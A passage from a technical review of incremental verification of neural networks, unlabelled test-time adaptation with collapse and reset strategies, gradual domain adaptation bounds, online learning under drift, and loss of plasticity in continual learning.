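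Coverage below 100% means that the verifier has not proved the requirement for the whole input set. In the tests with changing weights, it left about 6% of the inputs unproved even without shortcuts, so the proof is still incomplete with the 94-fold speed-up. Under changing inputs, the relaxed sets reduced coverage by three percentage points, while the Lipschitz bound did not reduce it. Even the 100% figures come from random sampling, which could miss a small unproved branch. Using more branches would raise coverage but take more time. In a separate test, coverage before applying interval networks was 70% with 400 branches, 90% with 500 and 100% with 600.

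Under changing inputs, reusing branches sped up verification much less for the dimming image, cutting the mean time from 64.0 to 36.9 seconds, a factor of 1.7. This is probably because every pixel darkens at once, so the new input set extends beyond the old one in every dimension. The verifier can then keep its splits but few of its old results. In the motion task, by contrast, only one of the nine inputs had a moving limit.

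Wei and Liu could not test the other two shortcuts on this image because of the violations. Reachable set relaxation widens branches that are already safe, and widening a branch cannot remove a violation from it. The Lipschitz lemma requires a margin between the outputs and the limits. Once an output has crossed a limit, $d_j-c_j^{T}y$ is negative, and so is the tolerated movement. The timings therefore measure how long the checks take, not how long the classifier could have run with a valid proof. When the weights changed and the image stayed fixed, combining reused branches with interval networks cut the time from 74.8 to 7.8 seconds.

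Wei and Liu also varied the motion network's depth and width, the number of branches, the number of changing inputs and the speed of change. Larger networks weakened the Lipschitz bound and the relaxed sets, but faster change reduced the savings most overall, because it makes old splits fit badly and uses up margins sooner. When a car enters a tunnel, the image probably moves outside every stored margin within a second, so the verifier would have to start from scratch when its answer is most urgent.

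Each shortcut also assumes that either the inputs or the weights change, but not both. When a network adapts to a drifting input stream, both change at once. One could combine relaxed input sets with an interval network, but the bounds would be looser than with either method alone.

### Reusing proofs between versions of a network

*Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) studies how to reuse a proof when engineers improve a network between releases. The method stores a set $S_i$ for each layer, such that the network maps each set into the next and the last set satisfies the requirement. If the input set grows, the verifier checks whether the first two layers still map the new inputs into $S_2$. If they do, the rest of the old proof applies unchanged.

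An existing proof can still hold after the input range grows, even when quick bounds suggest otherwise. In one example, a small network takes two inputs between −1 and 1, and interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 12 for one second-layer neuron. Raising the upper input limits to 1.1 raises that bound to 12.4, which is outside the stored set. The proof still holds because an exact calculation over only the first two layers shows that the neuron never exceeds 6.2.

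If the weights change too, the verifier checks whether each updated layer still maps $S_i$ into $S_{i+1}$. These small checks can run in parallel, and they cover a larger input set and new weights together.

Cheng and Yan tested repeated verification on a one-tenth-scale vehicle whose network uses a camera image to pick a point to steer towards. They recorded the range of each value entering the layers after the convolutions. Whenever a new image produced values outside these ranges, they enlarged the ranges and verified again. Across four cases, verification after an enlargement took between 0.16% and 5.27% of the original time. After fine-tuning, it took between 4.19% and 37.52%, counting only the longest of the parallel checks. However, they verified only the layers after the convolutions, because the tools could not handle the whole network. The proof therefore covers only internal values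 within the ranges and does not show that every relevant image produces such values.

### Reusing the search in complete verifiers

Wei and Liu's verifier may stop without an answer, but a complete verifier always finds a proof or a counterexample given enough time. Many complete verifiers split on neurons instead of inputs, with a particular ReLU on in one branch and off in the other. These splits form a search tree, and most of its branches end in a contradiction, which means that no violation can occur there.

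*Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Chi and colleagues, 2023) presents DeepInc, which stores this tree and checks whether each old contradiction still holds under the new weights. If the old network had a counterexample, DeepInc first searches the branch that contained it, then nearby branches. Yang and colleagues tested DeepInc on five ACAS Xu networks, which advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions and have six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, after randomly changing the weights by up to 5%. The standard verifier Marabou took twice as long in total, but DeepInc was slower in 19% of cases.

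DeepInc's advantage came mostly from networks that violated the requirement, where it was about 42 times as fast, compared with 1.6 times on networks that met it. In its slower runs on violating networks, the counterexample had moved to a different branch. No update in the tests changed the verdict, so the experiments don't show how DeepInc performs when an update makes a network start or stop violating the requirement, the cases that matter most to an operator.

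Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, describe a similar tool called IVAN. It removes from the old tree the splits that barely improved the bounds, and uses the rest to guide the new search. They also prove how far the last layer's weights can change before the old tree stops being sufficient. If a verifier has to show that $C^{T}y\ge 0$, and its lowest bound on this quantity is $b\ge 0$, the old tree still proves the requirement for any change of size

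$$\delta\le\frac{b}{\lVert C\rVert\,\eta},$$

where $\eta$ is the largest possible size of the vector entering the last layer. As in Wei and Liu's lemma, the tolerated change is the spare room divided by how strongly the change can affect the output.

In their main tests, Ugare and colleagues ran IVAN on copies of networks with weights rounded to 16 or 8 bits. IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as a fresh search on image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast on ACAS Xu. It helped most on hard problems. In one case, pruning the tree from 345 nodes to 28 cut the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. But when the researchers changed every weight at random by up to 10%, IVAN was slower than a fresh search on four of five networks, because reusing the old tree produced poor splits.

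The newest of these methods, from *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026), applies when the question changes but the network doesn't. It records each combination of on and off neurons that leads to a contradiction, called a conflict, so that a later search can skip any branch containing one. This is sound only if the new question refines the old one, meaning that its input set and its set of forbidden outputs lie inside the corresponding old sets. Refinement only adds constraints, so impossible combinations stay impossible, whereas removing constraints could make some of them possible.

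A drifting stream rarely meets this condition, because the input set around each new camera frame is not inside the previous one. One could first run the verifier on a larger set that covers the next few frames, then reuse its conflicts for each frame. Conflicts from a search that times out can also be useful. In one of Elsaleh and colleagues' tests, on a spacecraft docking controller, the verifier split the input set after a timeout and reused the conflicts on each half, which made it 1.92 times as fast. In another test, they looked for the largest change to an image of a handwritten digit that leaves the network's answer unchanged, and the speed-up was 1.35 times.

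| Work | What changes | Speed-up | Networks tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and Liu | Inputs or weights | 1.7 to 94 | 100 neurons per hidden layer in the motion task |
| Cheng and Yan | Inputs, weights or both | 19 to 625 for inputs, 2.7 to 24 for weights | Final layers of a small vehicle's network |
| Yang and colleagues | Weights | 2.0 overall | 300 neurons |
| Ugare and colleagues | Weights | 2.4 and 3.8 on average | 300 to 9,508 neurons |
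| Elsaleh and colleagues | Input or output sets | 1.35 and 1.92 | 512 neurons in the digit test |

These speed-ups aren't directly comparable because each study starts from a different verifier. The complete verifiers gain less speed but give definite answers when they finish. All the networks are small, and even the largest has only about one-sixteenth as many neurons as there are numbers in a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph. Those sizes describe the incremental experiments and aren't a limit on verification in general.

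### Wrong answers and unknown results

A proof that nearby inputs keep the network's own label doesn't show that the label is correct, and it causes another problem when the input changes slowly. If each frame differs from the last by 1/256 and the tolerance is 2/256, the next frame lies inside the set the verifier has just checked, so a successful proof guarantees that the next label equals the current one. If a distant shape gradually becomes recognisable as a pedestrian and the network correctly changes its label, at least one check must fail even though the network has made no mistake. Checking outputs against fixed physical limits, such as those on predicted speed in the motion task, avoids both problems.

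The verifier often reaches no answer. In the digit test, Elsaleh and colleagues' improved verifier found the largest safe change for 185 of 1,000 images before the timeout, compared with 160 without reused conflicts. Each image requires a series of checks, so these figures overstate how often a single check fails. In a different task, they cautiously treated a timeout as a violation. A car that did the same would have to stop whenever a check took too long, because continuing would mean driving without a proof.

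When Wei and Liu's algorithm returns "Need repair", it has a list of branches already proved and at least one that failed, but no rule for choosing new weights. Changing the weights may also invalidate the finished proofs, because the stored reachable sets and Lipschitz constant were computed for the old network. But if the new weights stay within an interval network that the verifier has already proved safe on the other branches, those proofs still hold, and only the failed branches need a new check.

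## Can a network adapt to new inputs without labels?

A verifier can show that a network fails on its new inputs, but it doesn't supply better weights. Test-time adaptation derives them from the unlabelled inputs. In the continual version that Maharana and colleagues survey, the adaptation program starts from the source model's weights $\theta_0$, receives inputs in batches, and usually makes one small update per batch. It can't access the training data, can store few or no old inputs, and receives no signal when conditions change.

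### Recomputing the normalisation statistics

The simplest method recomputes the batch normalisation statistics from each incoming batch and leaves all learned weights unchanged, as Press and colleagues did with ResNet-50.

*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) tested this on CIFAR-10-C, which applies ImageNet-C's corruptions to the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The source model averaged 73.5% accuracy over all 75 combinations of corruption and severity. New statistics raised this to 85.6%, and at the highest severity from 56.5% to 79.6%. Accuracy fell in seven of the 75 conditions, all mild, such as slight brightening, where the source model was already at least 90% accurate. Those conditions left almost nothing to correct, and statistics from 200 images are noisier than those from the whole training set.

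Smaller batches make the noise worse. On DomainNet-126, a set of photographs, drawings and paintings, Sójka and colleagues measured an accuracy of 54.7% for the source model, 54.4% with statistics from 64 images and 49.6% with statistics from ten. Consecutive video frames also make a biased sample, because they show nearly the same scene.

### Minimising entropy

Tent, a method from 2021, recomputes the statistics and also trains the scale $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$ of each normalisation layer. Its loss is the average entropy of the network's predictions on a batch of $B$ inputs with $C$ classes:

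$$\mathcal L=\frac{H(p^{(1)})+\dots+H(p^{(B)})}{B},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_{k=1}^{C}p_k\ln p_k.$$

Here $p^{(i)}$ holds the network's class probabilities for input $i$, and $H$ is the entropy. Entropy is zero when the network puts all its probability on one class and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. Minimising it therefore makes the network more confident. With two classes, a score $z$ and $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$, the slope is

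$$-\frac{d\mathcal L}{dz}=z\,p(1-p),$$

so each update pushes positive scores up and negative scores down. It strengthens whatever answer the network already gives, right or wrong.

Minimising entropy can still correct mistakes, because all inputs share the same weights. In the earlier two-class example, it moves the threshold towards values where inputs are rarer. After a shift of 0.5, class A centres on −0.5 and the gap between the classes lies at 0.5. Inputs become rarer between these two points, so the threshold moves right from 0 to 0.5, and the error falls from 8.0% back to 2.3%.

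After a single jump of 1.5, class A is centred on 0.5, to the right of the old threshold. Inputs become rarer further left, so the threshold moves left until the network classifies every input as B, and the error rises from 42% to 50%. When the inputs move the same distance in three steps of 0.5, with an update after each step, the final error is 2.3%.

The loss does not rule out collapse, because a network that always answers "B" with full confidence has zero entropy, which is lower than any useful classifier in this example can reach.

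Guha Majumdar and Saha found that Tent improved on the source model by an average of 13.3 points and new statistics alone by 12.2, with heavily overlapping confidence intervals. Most of the benefit on this benchmark thus came from the new statistics, which require no training. Tent helped most where the source model was worst. Under severe impulse noise, the source model scored 27.1%, new statistics alone 63.7% and Tent 67.0%. On slightly brightened images, both methods did worse than the source model, Tent by 1.1 points and new statistics alone by 0.8.

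EATA, from 2022, restricts what Tent learns from. It skips inputs whose entropy exceeds $0.4\ln C$. With ten classes, this excludes a prediction that gives its top class less than about 80% if the other classes share the rest equally. It also skips inputs whose predictions resemble the average of those already used, and adds a penalty

$$\lambda\sum_i F_i(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2,$$

where $F_i$ estimates how strongly weight $i$ affects the network's predictions.

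Guha Majumdar and Saha's version of EATA scored within 0.1 points of new statistics alone, so it was hardly learning, probably because they set the similarity limit to 0.05. A confident prediction has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt C$ with an even average over $C$ classes, which is 0.03 for 1,000 classes but 0.32 for ten. With ten classes the filter would reject almost every input, so this result is weak evidence of how EATA performs with suitable settings.

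### Why small steps can succeed where one jump fails

The result of the three small shifts holds more generally. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, analysed gradual self-training, in which each model labels the next set of inputs $S_t$ and a new model trains on those pseudo-labels:

$$\theta_t=\arg\min_\theta\sum_{x\in S_t}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\hat y_{t-1}(x)\big).$$

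Here $\hat y_{t-1}(x)$ is the previous model's answer for $x$. A network trained on yearbook portraits from 1905 to 1935 reached 98% accuracy on portraits from those years but 75% on portraits from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later portraits raised accuracy on them to 77%. Self-training first on 14,000 unlabelled portraits from the years between, in chronological order, gave 84%.

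Their explanation uses the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the inputs nearest to it. If a linear classifier separates the classes with a margin of $1/R$ and no input moves further than $\rho<1/R$, every input stays on the correct side. The pseudo-labels are then all correct, and training on them restores the full margin before the next step. A jump larger than the margin can move a whole class across the boundary, and the classifier then trains on wrong pseudo-labels.

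Real classifiers start with some errors. Let $L_t$ be a loss between 0 and 1 that also penalises correct answers close to the boundary, and let $\alpha^*$ be the lowest loss that any allowed classifier achieves on the new data. With $n$ unlabelled inputs per step, Kumar, Ma and Liang prove that, with high probability,

$$L_t\le\frac{2}{1-\rho R}\,L_{t-1}+\alpha^*+O\!\left(\frac1{\sqrt n}\right).$$

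The factor in front of $L_{t-1}$ is at least 2 however small the shift. The bound therefore allows a starting loss of 1% to grow to 64% in six steps, and after seven it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. On some constructed streams the loss does grow exponentially, doubling about every two steps until it reaches 50%, even with unlimited unlabelled data, so a better proof could not rule out exponential growth.

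Such streams are worst cases. If each class has a round normal distribution, a nearly optimal starting classifier can follow the shift to an optimal final one, given unlimited unlabelled inputs. Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replaced the exponential bound with one that grows linearly in the number of steps $T$:

$$\varepsilon_T\le\varepsilon_0+O\!\left(T\Delta+\frac{T}{\sqrt n}\right)+\tilde O\!\left(\frac1{\sqrt{nT}}\right).$$

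$\Delta$ is the average Wasserstein distance between consecutive distributions, so $T\Delta$ is the length of the path. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) attributes the last term to the total number of inputs, $nT$, because the algorithm sees $n$ inputs at each of $T$ steps. If the path length is fixed, more steps shrink the last term but increase the sampling error term $T/\sqrt n$, so an intermediate number of steps is best.

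The theorem's linear bound limits the harm that self-training can do. It doesn't prove that self-training helps, because the first lemma in the same paper implies a bound of $\varepsilon_0+O(T\Delta)$ for the source model with no adaptation. The evidence that it helps comes from experiments such as the one on portraits.

The exponential analysis also assumes that the share of each class stays constant and that every input changes only a little. The second assumption fails when new conditions gradually take up a larger share of the inputs, because an image from the new conditions differs just as much from the old ones even while such images are rare. Kumar, Ma and Liang found that gradual self-training didn't help in that case. Gradual self-training therefore suits a slowly darkening sky better than stretches of shade that become longer over time.

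They also found that the method needs a limit on the size of the weights. Without one, the old model already fits its own pseudo-labels perfectly, so training on them need not change it. Removing the limit cut accuracy from 84% to 77% on the portraits and from 88% to 46% on slowly rotating digits.

When inputs change abruptly, a method can try to construct the missing intermediate steps. *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) models the change as a continuous path and reports 87.6% on portraits. The method still benefits from real intermediate data, since removing the intermediate rotation caused the largest loss in its test on digits.

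### Learning from a moving-average teacher

CoTTA, from 2022, tries to slow the growth of errors by using two copies of the network. The student trains on each batch, and the teacher supplies its pseudo-labels. Both start at $\theta_0$. After each batch the teacher moves slightly towards the student:

$$\theta_n^{\text{te}}=\beta\,\theta_{n-1}^{\text{te}}+(1-\beta)\,\theta_n^{\text{st}},$$

where the averaging factor $\beta$ is typically 0.999. CoTTA also averages the teacher's predictions over several altered copies of an image, and returns a few randomly chosen weights to their source values at each step.

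Sójka and colleagues expand the update rule to show what the teacher consists of after $n$ batches:

$$\theta_n^{\text{te}}=\beta^n\theta_0+(1-\beta)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\beta^{\,n-i}\,\theta_i^{\text{st}}.$$

The direct weight on the source model, $\beta^n$, goes to zero. One pass through ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, at the usual 5,000 images each, takes about 1,170 batches of 64. By then $\beta^n$ is 0.31, and after three passes it is 0.03.

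That alone doesn't prove harm, because the student's weights also began at $\theta_0$. To see how errors enter, split each student update $j$ into the step $d_j$ that true labels would have produced and an error $e_j$ from wrong pseudo-labels. Substituting these into the sum gives

$$\theta_n^{\text{te}}=\theta_0+\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(1-\beta^{\,n-j+1}\big)(d_j+e_j).$$

A new error has a weight of only 0.001 in the teacher at first. After a thousand batches, its weight is 0.63 and still rising towards 1. Averaging therefore delays errors but doesn't remove them unless later errors cancel earlier ones. They tend not to cancel, because a damaged teacher produces more wrong pseudo-labels of the same kind, which damage the student further.

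If $\beta=1$, the teacher stays at $\theta_0$ and this loop can't start. Some of the teacher's pseudo-labels are still wrong, but the student's mistakes don't make them worse. Sójka and colleagues compared the two kinds of teacher without CoTTA's other safeguards. They used a consistency loss, which trains the student to match the teacher's predictions, and a contrastive loss, which pulls together the features of two altered versions of one image and pushes apart those of different images.

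| Loss and teacher | ImageNet-C, once | ImageNet-C, 20 times | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 18.0% | 16.8% |
| Consistency, moving average | 27.3% | 7.9% | 1.6% |
| Consistency, fixed | 28.8% | 31.3% | 27.2% |
| Contrastive, moving average | 35.5% | 22.1% | 5.8% |
| Contrastive, fixed | 35.4% | 36.9% | 31.8% |

A single pass shows almost none of the drop in accuracy. With the moving-average teacher, accuracy began to fall after the second or third pass, depending on the loss function.

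The fixed teacher prevented collapse, but when combined with the consistency loss, it may have had no other benefit. Elsewhere in the same study, recomputing the normalisation statistics in batches of 64, with no training, gave practically the same scores, 31.4% on the repeated ImageNet-C and 27.3% on CCC. Only the contrastive loss clearly improved on those scores.

A fixed teacher can also limit the student's accuracy. The complete CoTTA reached 52.8% on the repeated ImageNet-C in batches of 64, and fixing its teacher cut this to 35.4%. However, CoTTA's accuracy depended heavily on its settings. In batches of ten, it scored 3.8%, while the version with a fixed teacher scored 27.6%. With ten times the learning rate, the scores were 4.1% and 25.7%. An operator without labels can't easily tell which settings are safe.

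*CTTA-T* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) varies the averaging factor for text models. The teacher moves further towards the student when the statistics of recent inputs have changed more. This speeds up adaptation after a large shift, but pseudo-labels are least reliable then, so the method discards inconsistent predictions and resets some randomly chosen weights to their source values.

### How long an adapting network stays stable

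Guha Majumdar and Saha seem to contradict these results. They ran Tent for 256 consecutive batches of severely corrupted CIFAR-10 images without a reset and found no collapse. When Gaussian noise returned after 160 batches of other corruptions, accuracy was 76.4%, up from 74.4% the first time. But when Sójka and colleagues ran Tent on the same benchmark, with all 15 corruptions repeated 20 times, its accuracy averaged 20.1%.

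Both studies ran Tent on a WideResNet-28 from the same public collection, and both measured 56.5% for the starting model at the highest severity. So neither the starting model nor the method explains the difference.

The difference in stream length is the most likely explanation. The accuracies that Guha Majumdar and Saha report are consistent with batches of 64, so their stream probably had about 16,000 images, or nine minutes of video at 30 frames per second. The repeated benchmark has 3 million images, or about 28 hours of video, and requires roughly 180 times as many updates at that batch size. Differences in learning rate may also contribute. The number of updates can't be the only cause, because Tent did better with batches of ten, at 39.0%, even though it made over six times as many updates.

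Adaptation probably collapses sooner on harder images, because more of the pseudo-labels are wrong from the start. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) tested EATA without its penalty on all three levels of CCC. EATA beat the source model by nine points on the easy level and two on the medium level, but collapsed on the hard level. The images in CCC change gradually, but that was not enough to keep adaptation stable on the hard level. Nine minutes of stable adaptation is therefore weak evidence that a network would stay stable in a car that adapts all day.

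### Resetting to the source model

Restoring the source weights erases accumulated errors, whatever their cause. RDumb, which Press and colleagues introduced with CCC, applies EATA's filters without the penalty and restores every weight after each 1,000 batches. Lim and colleagues compared it with their own method, which uses the network's predictions to determine when to reset and how many layers to restore. They also added both kinds of reset to ROID, which continually blends the adapted weights with the source weights.

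| Accuracy on CCC | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| EATA without penalty | 43.2% | 19.0% | 0.3% |
| EATA | 49.5% | 39.2% | 0.8% |
| RDumb | 49.5% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
| ROID | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| ROID, reset every 1,000 batches | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| ROID, adaptive resets | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

Resetting the network on a fixed schedule rescued the filtered method on the medium and hard levels. But the resets can come too late, after the network has collapsed, or too early, when it has only just adapted. Accuracy drops after each reset, and the network has to relearn the current conditions.

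The adaptive method relies on a symptom of collapse, which is that the network assigns almost every input to a few classes. It averages the class scores over a batch, converts them to probabilities $\hat p_c$, and computes

$$\mathcal C_t=\sum_{c=1}^{C}\hat p_c\log\hat p_c.$$

This value is $-\ln C$ when the predictions cover all classes evenly and 0 when they all fall in one class. If it exceeds its running average, the program restores the layers nearest the output, and a larger excess means more layers are restored. Lim and colleagues chose these layers because earlier work found that wrong labels corrupt the last layers first. A penalty then pulls important weights back towards their averages from before the reset.

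Predictions can also become concentrated without any collapse, for example on a street full of pedestrians. The running average adjusts to a lasting imbalance, but a brief one can trigger a needless reset. In one experiment, a lower threshold caused more needless resets and still improved accuracy, so a needless partial reset seems to do little harm.

On the hard level, accuracy depended on both when the network was reset and how much of it was restored. In one comparison the complete method scored 21.4%, against 17.2% with resets at fixed intervals and 16.0% when each reset restored the whole network. The headline gain of 44% is relative. Accuracy rose from 15.4% to 22.2%, so more than three-quarters of the hard images were still misclassified. Lim and colleagues also tuned their settings on a held-out part of the hard level, which may favour the method there.

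*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) instead resets the network when the entropy of its predictions departs sharply from its recent average. On medium CCC, this raised RDumb's accuracy from 41.6% to 44.2%, with most of the gain on the fastest-changing streams. Full resets worked better than moving all the weights part of the way back. Lim and colleagues found partial resets better, but they restored only the last layers, so the two findings are compatible. Mishra's evidence is weaker because the paper gives its average gain as 2–3 points in one place and 3–5 in another.

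### One input at a time

A car can't wait for a batch of 64 frames before it reacts, but updating on one image at a time removes the averaging that makes the statistics and the gradient less noisy. Each unusual image then changes the weights immediately, which also gives more influence to an attacker who controls the inputs.

Doloriel, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Sensitivity-Guidance in Strict Online Setting*, studied this case with ViT-B16, which has no batch normalisation. Their method, SEGA, blanks out about a tenth and then a fifth of each image and measures how much the prediction's entropy changes. Large changes suggest that the prediction depends on fragile details. SEGA skips the 20% of images with the smallest changes, because the network can learn little from them. It restores the source weights when the running average of the changes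 exceeds seven times its lowest value so far.

On severely corrupted ImageNet-C images, SEGA had an error rate of 37.1%, against 55.8% for the unadapted source model and 40.8% for RDumb. Without its reset and skipping rules, SEGA's error was 62.2%, worse than with no adaptation. The reset rule alone lowered it to 37.7%. Skipping inputs was evidently not enough without resets to undo bad updates. Skipping alone lowered the error to 49.0% on ImageNet-C but raised it from 17.4% to 67.0% on CIFAR-10-C, where using both rules gave 10.8%.

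Resets mattered even more when the corruption could change from one image to the next. SEGA's error rose only to 39.7%, while the error of M2A, a related method without resets, rose from 42.4% to 89.6%. SEGA took about five times as long as the source model on the same images. If the reported 224 seconds cover one corruption's 5,000 images, SEGA took about 45 milliseconds per image, which is longer than the 33 milliseconds between frames at 30 frames per second.

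### Adapting without pseudo-labels

Swinnen and Tuytelaars (2026), in *Remembering by Reconstructing*, avoid pseudo-labels by giving the network a second task that supplies its own correct answers. The network hides part of each video frame and tries to reconstruct it, and the true pixels reveal the error. Before deployment, engineers train a small set of weight changes $\Delta_k$ for each known environment on labelled data. In use, all of these stay frozen and only their proportions $c_k$ change:

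$$\theta=\theta_0+\sum_{k=1}^{N}c_k\,\Delta_k.$$

The program adjusts the proportions every 16 frames to reduce the reconstruction error. This works if the changes that best reconstruct the current scene also give the best answers for it. That is plausible because engineers trained both tasks together in each environment.

Because the method adjusts so few numbers, a bad update can't overwrite what the network has learned, and later frames can reverse the update. For the same reason, the method can adapt only to mixtures of environments for which engineers had labels. A car could recover its night-time settings within seconds at dusk, but it couldn't learn to read a washed-out traffic light if none of its training environments contained one.

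## Can a network keep learning online when labels or feedback arrive?

Correct labels let a network learn about conditions that none of its training environments contained, such as the washed-out traffic light. They also remove the main danger of pseudo-labels, since the network no longer trains on its own mistakes. A network that keeps training can still adapt too slowly to a change, forget what it knew, or gradually become unable to learn anything new.

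### Following a moving target

Online gradient descent updates the weights $\theta$ after every labelled example or small batch:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,g_t.$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss on the new example and $\eta$ is the step size. When the data change, the best weights $\theta_t^*$ change too, and the updates have to track them.

Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, bound how far behind it stays. Suppose the loss has curvature of at least $\mu$ in every direction, the gradient noise has variance of at most $\sigma^2$, and the best weights move by a root-mean-square distance of at most $\Delta$ per step. Then

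$$\mathbb E\lVert\theta_t-\theta_t^*\rVert^2\;\lesssim\;(1-\mu\eta)^t\lVert\theta_0-\theta_0^*\rVert^2+\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{\mu}+\left(\frac{\Delta}{\mu\eta}\right)^2 .$$

The symbol $\lesssim$ means that the inequality holds up to an unspecified constant factor. The first term is the starting error, which decays over time. The second term comes from noise and, with a fixed step size, remains even if the drift stops. The third term is present only while the drift continues.

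A network with a single weight shows where the lasting terms come from. Each update closes a fraction $\mu\eta$ of the gap between the weight and its target, and then the target moves by $\Delta$. The gap stops growing at $\Delta/(\mu\eta)$, where each update closes as much of it as the target's movement adds. A larger step closes the gap faster, but it also moves the weight more in response to the peculiarities of each example, which adds the noise term.

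With $\mu=\sigma^2=1$ and the constants dropped, the lasting squared error is $\eta+\Delta^2/\eta^2$, which is lowest at $\eta=(2\Delta^2)^{1/3}$. For a drift of $\Delta=0.001$ per step, the best step size is about 0.013 and the error is about 0.019. For $\Delta=0.1$, the best step size is about 0.27 and the error is about 0.41.

| Step size | Error, drift of 0.001 | Error, drift of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
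| 0.013 | 0.019 | about 60 |
| 0.06 | 0.06 | 2.8 |
| 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.41 |

No fixed step size suits both slow and fast drift. A step size tuned for slow drift gives roughly 150 times the achievable error when drift is fast, and one tuned for fast drift gives about 14 times the achievable error when drift is slow. An abrupt jump resets the first term of the bound to a new value. The term then takes about 350 updates to fall to 1% of that value with a step size of 0.013, and about 15 updates with a step size of 0.27.

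Averaging over batches doesn't avoid this trade-off. A batch of $B$ examples divides the noise variance by $B$, but the target moves $B$ times as far between updates. With a step size of $B\eta$, the bound therefore gives the same lasting error as it does for single examples with a step size of $\eta$.

Late labels make tracking worse because they pull the weights towards an old target. In the one-weight example, a delay of $k$ steps adds $k\Delta$ to the gap. With a drift of $\Delta = 0.001$ per step and a step size of 0.013, a delay of 100 steps raises the gap from about 0.08 to 0.18.

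Cutler and colleagues recommend starting with a large step size and repeatedly moving it halfway towards the best final value. This reaches the target sooner when drift is slow relative to the noise. However, the best final value depends on $\Delta$ and $\sigma$, which an operator has to estimate. After a jump, something also has to detect the change and raise the step size again.

The theorem also requires $\eta\le 1/(2L)$, where $L$ is the largest curvature, so it allows a step size of 0.27 only if $L$ is at most about 1.8. A deep network's loss doesn't curve upwards in every direction, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the bound there, though the bound can still serve as a guide. The theorem can apply to a linear last layer trained on frozen features, with a penalty on large weights.

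### Forgetting the old conditions

A network that follows its target perfectly may perform poorly when earlier conditions return. In the two-class example, a threshold that has moved to 1 misclassifies 25% of inputs if the shift disappears. Gradient descent does not preserve the old threshold because it reduces error only on the current data, which contain no examples from the earlier conditions.

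The most direct remedy is replay, in which the program keeps a small buffer of old labelled examples and mixes them into each update. If half the examples are old, the threshold settles at 0.5, the earlier compromise, and the error rate is 8% in both conditions. However, replay requires storage, and privacy rules may forbid keeping the data.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) needs no old examples during later training. It penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier data, and EATA borrows this penalty for test-time adaptation. For a single weight with a quadratic loss, the result is a weighted average of the old and new best values. If the penalty is nine times as strong as the loss on the new data, a threshold that should move from 0 to 1 stops at 0.1, and error on the new data remains at 21%. *NeuMoSync* (2026) reports that EWC shows a significant loss of plasticity, the ability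 to learn new things.

Engineers can also freeze some of the network's layers, which keeps those layers from forgetting but also stops them from learning a missing feature. *A Simple Baseline for Stable and Plastic Neural Networks* (2025) instead gradually reduces the size of updates to the lower layers during training.

### Losing the ability to learn

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) asked whether a network that has already learned many tasks can still learn the next one, which is a separate question from whether it forgets the old ones.

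The researchers randomly paired the 1,000 classes of ImageNet to make a long sequence of two-class tasks, such as telling stop signs from school buses. For each task, the network made 250 passes through 1,200 small training images and was then tested on 200 others. It kept its weights from one task to the next, except those in the output layer, which were reset. Later tasks were no harder than earlier ones because the pairs were random, and the network never had to remember an old pair. A fall in accuracy could therefore only mean that the network was learning less well.

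The preprint *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) reports that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear classifier. The decline appeared with many architectures, optimisers and step sizes, though these settings affected when it began.

In a second experiment, an 18-layer network learned the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 five at a time, while still training on all the earlier ones. At first it did better than a network retrained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and by the time it had all 100, its accuracy was 5% lower. This comparison is closer to the choice an engineer faces, and the drop in accuracy is much smaller than on the ImageNet sequence.

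Three internal changes accompanied the decline. More ReLU neurons output zero for every input, so they received no gradient and stopped learning. The weights grew, which tends to slow gradient descent. The remaining neurons also became more alike, leaving fewer distinct features to build on. On handwritten digits whose pixels were reshuffled for each of 800 tasks, up to a quarter of the neurons became inactive in this way under ordinary gradient descent, and about 60% did under Adam. These changes don't fully explain the decline, because dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, made it worse without affecting any of the three much.

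Continual backpropagation, the remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, replaces neurons that contribute little. For each neuron $i$ with output $h_i$ and outgoing weights $w_{ik}$, it keeps a running score

$$u_i\leftarrow 0.99\,u_i+0.01\,\lvert h_i\rvert\sum_k\lvert w_{ik}\rvert .$$

After each ordinary gradient update, the algorithm does the following in every hidden layer.

1. Update the scores and ages of the neurons.
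2. Add a tiny fraction of the number of mature neurons to a counter.
3. When the counter exceeds 1, pick the mature neuron with the lowest score.
4. Give it new random incoming weights and set its outgoing weights to zero, so that the new neuron doesn't disturb the output.
5. Protect it from replacement until it has had time to become useful.

On CIFAR-100, the method replaced a fraction $10^{-5}$ of each layer's neurons per update, or about one neuron every 200 updates in a layer of 512. This removed the loss of plasticity there, and the method also did best on the ImageNet sequence.

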